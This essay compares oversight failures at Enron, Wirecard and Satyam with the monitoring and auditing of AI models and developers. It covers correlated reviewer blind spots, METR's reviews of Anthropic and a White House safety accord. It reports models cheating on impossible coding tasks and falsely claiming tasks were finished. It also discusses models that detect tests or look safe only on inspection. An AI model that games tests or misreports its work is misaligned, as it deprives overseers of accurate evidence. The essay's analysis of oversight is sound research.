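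Even honest reviewers add little if they all make the same mistakes. If three AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. But if they are copies of one model, and one error in ten lies in a blind spot they share, each can still miss 20% overall while all three together miss about 10%. Adding more copies hardly lowers that 10%. The documents from Wirecard's partners and trustee were likewise not independent checks.

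### Errors where the reviewers are weakest

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under one popular plan, AI agents would do a growing share of this research. People would decide whether to use each new generation of agents by relying on safety evidence that the previous generation had helped gather.

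Bowkis and colleagues think this plan could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks have clear answers, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. Others require judgments that people often get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behavior in the real world. An agent trained on people's approval will learn to avoid the errors they notice, so its remaining errors will mostly be ones they miss.

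An invented example shows the effect. An AI system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After each round, training eliminates exactly the errors they caught:

| Round | Errors made | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| 2 | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 14% |

Errors fall by 83% between the first round and the third, but the number of errors caught falls by 97%, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. By the third round, about 95% of the remaining errors are subtle.

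Enron's long-term gas contracts posed a similar problem, because the later years, which no market price could check, left the most room for error.

AI systems could also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later systems might justify their conclusions with arguments that people cannot follow.

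So far, the evidence that AI systems are under pressure to look successful is stronger than the evidence that they make undetectable errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of samples. Researchers caught these cases because they already knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their argument is mainly a forecast about harder work.

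Complexity may explain more failures in supervising AI than it did in the frauds. Auditors and directors could usually have understood the decisive fact if they had been given it, but many failed to ask for it. A reviewer of an AI system's research could ask every reasonable question, receive complete answers and still approve a mistaken conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of scalable oversight, including debate, will solve this problem, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. A hundred studies suggesting that a model is safe are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

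### How AI systems differ from managers

Some differences between AI systems and managers should make AI easier to supervise, but most also have a drawback:

| Feature of AI systems | How it helps overseers | How it can hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy a model | They can repeat a task many times and change one detail at a time | Copies may share the same blind spots |
| Researchers can inspect a model's internal calculations | They may find signs of deception that its behavior does not reveal | Training against those signs may produce a model that only appears safe inside |
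| Developers can retrain a model | They can correct a known fault in every copy | Training for approval also rewards work that merely looks right |
| Models can work quickly and in large numbers | AI reviewers can read every document and need not rely on a sample | They may produce more evidence than people can check for shared flaws |

Supervisors of AI systems have a major advantage over corporate boards and auditors because they can repeat a task. Google could compare two similar training runs, but nobody can rerun Enron with a stricter audit committee to see whether Fastow would have behaved differently. These experiments are less informative if a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior, and Bowkis and colleagues note that models can notice clues that a human reviewer would not check.

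Overseers of companies cannot read a manager's thoughts, although they sometimes find a revealing email or a secretly recorded call. Karnofsky considered inspecting a model's internal workings a major hope for overseeing AI, but wrote that researchers could decode only parts of a model, or all of a very small, deliberately simplified one. He thought it would be harder for a model to disguise its internal workings than its behavior.

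Overseers can also limit what an AI system is allowed to do, just as Enron's board could have refused to let Fastow run LJM. Such limits can work even if nobody understands the system. But Karnofsky expects systems without them to become more useful eventually, which would put developers under commercial pressure to remove the limits.

Frauds that invented profits also tended to run out of real cash. A mistaken assessment of an AI system's safety may not have this weakness, because it creates no debt that falls due. In science, later experiments often expose errors and lead to their correction, as happened with the 19th-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, because an error might become clear only after people had started using a dangerous system.

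Supervisors most need independent checks on an AI system's work when nobody will learn the right answer until it is too late to act on it. If the system writes software that crashes or makes trades that lose money, the company soon notices and can usually recover from the mistake.

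## Auditing AI companies with methods borrowed from finance

An AI developer supervises its models, but outsiders must supervise the developer, and in that relationship the company is the agent. The public, investors and governments know much less about the models than the company does, and they rely on what it tells them about safety. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, compared developers with tobacco companies, which for about fifty years hid evidence that their products were harmful. A developer may also avoid looking for problems it does not want to find.

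### What Enron's auditors lacked

Anderljung and colleagues used Enron as their example of failed outside scrutiny. They gave four reasons for the failure: the auditors were not independent of managers, the auditors had incentives not to criticize managers, auditing standards were formulaic, and the committee overseeing the auditor lacked expertise and resources. To avoid such failures in AI, they proposed six requirements, abbreviated ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise.

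The first two reasons fit Enron well, since Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the company. Lack of expertise is a weaker explanation, because a former accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee. Andersen's partners also discussed their doubts privately but kept them from the committee. An auditor with expertise and access can still keep quiet, so independence was probably the most important of the six requirements at Enron.

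Anderljung and colleagues take independence to mean that the developer gives up some control over who does the work and how they are paid, what they investigate, what they may see, and who learns the results. A developer that controls only access can still block an investigation, even if somebody else pays for it.

A searching attitude, as they use the term, means that outsiders should try to discover unknown dangers as well as run standard tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during regulators' tests, and a developer could similarly tune a model to a known test. They recommend having several teams compete to expose a model's flaws and paying more to those that succeed. The teams would then have a motive to find trouble similar to a short seller's, and they would also have access that short sellers never have.

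### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues developed a more detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Some of them work for organizations that already assess AI systems, so they have an interest in promoting such work. Their plan grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
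|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Much of what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out material deception | Nothing that could hide such deception | Not yet feasible |

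Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent its employees use. An auditor with the lowest level of access could test the monitoring software but would have to trust the company about where it runs. With more access, the auditor could read the monitoring records and question staff. But the company might keep a second set of records, as Satyam did with its bank statements. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that no unrecorded agents existed, which is much harder than checking the recorded ones.

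Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for both technical and organizational reasons. One likely difficulty is that an auditor can check a company's cash against its bank's records, but an AI developer may hold the only full record of how it trained and used a model. The auditor also has to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarize it for them. If an AI system wrote the summary, the auditor would also have to check that it was complete and not misleading.

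AAL-4 would promise more than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit, which forgery and collusion can defeat.

### Remedies and the failures behind them

Most of the plan's main proposals have a counterpart in the fraud cases, which also show where each could fall short:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: disclosed financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers | Andersen audited deals on which it had advised | Friendships and shared workplaces can also create bias |
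| Access to internal records, models and staff | EY approved Wirecard's accounts without bank statements for the escrow deposits | The company can still forge or withhold records |
| Payment that does not come from the audited company | Enron could take its fees elsewhere | An unpaid auditor still needs the company's permission to see anything |
| An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation | American accountants largely policed themselves until 2002 | Satyam's auditors added back-dated papers to their files before an inspection |

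Of the methods borrowed from finance, inspecting the auditors themselves probably has the best evidence behind it. Foreign accounting firms that the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, could inspect reported more problems at their clients than firms it could not inspect. Brundage and colleagues propose that the government approve the standards for inspecting AI auditors but leave the work to a nonprofit, which they expect to adapt faster than a public agency.

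They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can do harm even if the developer uses it only internally. Wirecard shows the danger of examining only part of a company, since Germany's regulator supervised its bank but not the group that reported most of the false profit.

Audit findings can go out of date faster in AI than in finance. A company's annual accounts describe a year that is over, but a developer can change a model at any time, so a finding about it may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

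### Internal auditors who report to the board

Large companies often employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls and report to the board as well as to managers. An AI developer could use such a team to check whether its safety controls work and whether staff fix known faults. The board would then have a source of information besides the managers who want to release the next model.

Internal auditors have an advantage over outsiders because they work with the company's systems every day. In the survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, internal auditors uncovered far more frauds than external auditors, although most of the survey's cases were thefts by employees. At an AI company, an internal team would probably be better at catching an engineer who switched off a safety check than at catching a chief executive who wanted it off.

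Enron's experience also suggests that reporting to the board is useful only if directors follow up on what they hear. The company's directors received a page that rated several accounting practices as high risk, and nobody asked for a second opinion. The internal auditors must also be trustworthy. After the fraud at Satyam, the Indian accountants' institute permanently removed the company's head of internal audit from its register.

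### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by the developer Anthropic. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic defended eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

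Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion becomes weaker as the models improve.

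Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If a dangerous model and a safe one would probably get the same review, a favorable review is only weak evidence that the company's model is safe.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. METR therefore gave the public the kind of candid assessment that Andersen's partners had not given even to Enron's directors, though only because Anthropic allowed it.

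Anthropic decides how much METR sees, and the amount has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined the model Claude Opus 4.6, the company supplied other materials along with an unredacted report. The terms of three later assessments also differed:

| Assessment | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary |
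| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| November 2026, AI's effect on the pace of research | A private risk report and extensive other data | Redact confidential information |

The September assessment was preliminary, and METR (2026) did it under an unpaid agreement. Ten working days is still much shorter than the six months of outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 as a minimum before release.

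The more open November assessment led METR to a sharper conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster, so readers could check little of the reasoning. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, whereas Enron's investors had no comparable notice of what its auditor knew.

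Reviewers can also catch simple mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

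### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of supervision:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
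- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The committee and the external auditor resemble those at a listed company, but they lack the same legal backing because the accord creates no new legal duties. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

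In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

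Each company hires its own auditor and so presumably pays it, as Enron paid Andersen. The December commitments set no minimum for what auditors may see, so each company negotiates access with its auditor. At Wirecard, the auditor's refusal to confirm the cash brought the company down within days. Under the commitments, an AI developer could still release a model if its auditor refused to endorse its controls.

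Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and states that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

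### Are there enough independent auditors?

A month before Anthropic announced these terms, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building shared with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

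METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not silenced it, though nobody can tell whether the criticism would have been harsher without them. METR can also afford to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. It has shown that one organization can examine several developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

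Money will not quickly solve every shortage of expertise. Anderljung and colleagues note that only a few government bodies may have the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire specialists as subcontractors.

The objection that the developer can revoke the auditor's authority is harder to answer, since only a law or a binding contract could prevent that. Legal power is not enough by itself, however, as Germany's regulator had more authority over Wirecard than METR has over Anthropic and used it against Wirecard's critics.

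### Auditing without agreed standards

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Financial auditors compare accounts with established rules, but AI developers do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned during training to do well on it.

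Without such standards, auditors may look for items that are easy to tick off, which Brundage and colleagues list among the most urgent dangers to their own plan. At Enron, some approval forms for Andrew Fastow's deals arrived with the boxes already checked.

A weak audit can also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and an auditor clears all the safe ones but recognizes only four of the dangerous ones. Six of the 96 cleared models are then dangerous. The audit has reduced the share of dangerous models from 10% to about 6%, but a government that took the auditor's approval as proof of safety might drop precautions that would have protected people from those six.

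One reply is that auditors can check many claims before the science is settled. They can find out whether a company runs the monitoring it describes, follows its own safety policy and reports its survey results correctly. These checks would not answer the largest question, so the auditor would have to state plainly which claims the audit covered.

Accounting also shows that detailed rules can do harm as well as good. Enron designed entities around the rule that outsiders must supply 3% of the capital, and the rule distracted attention from who would bear the losses. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose that standards define what auditors must find out and let auditors choose the methods. Under the accord, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they have an obvious interest in lenient ones.

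Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about how much of the evidence should be public. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on judgments they cannot examine. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication alone is not enough, because some details could help attackers or competitors and others need an expert to interpret them. A developer could partly satisfy both by publishing its test methods and results while showing trade secrets only to auditors. METR's November assessment shows that this division can be difficult, since the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions was largely what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.
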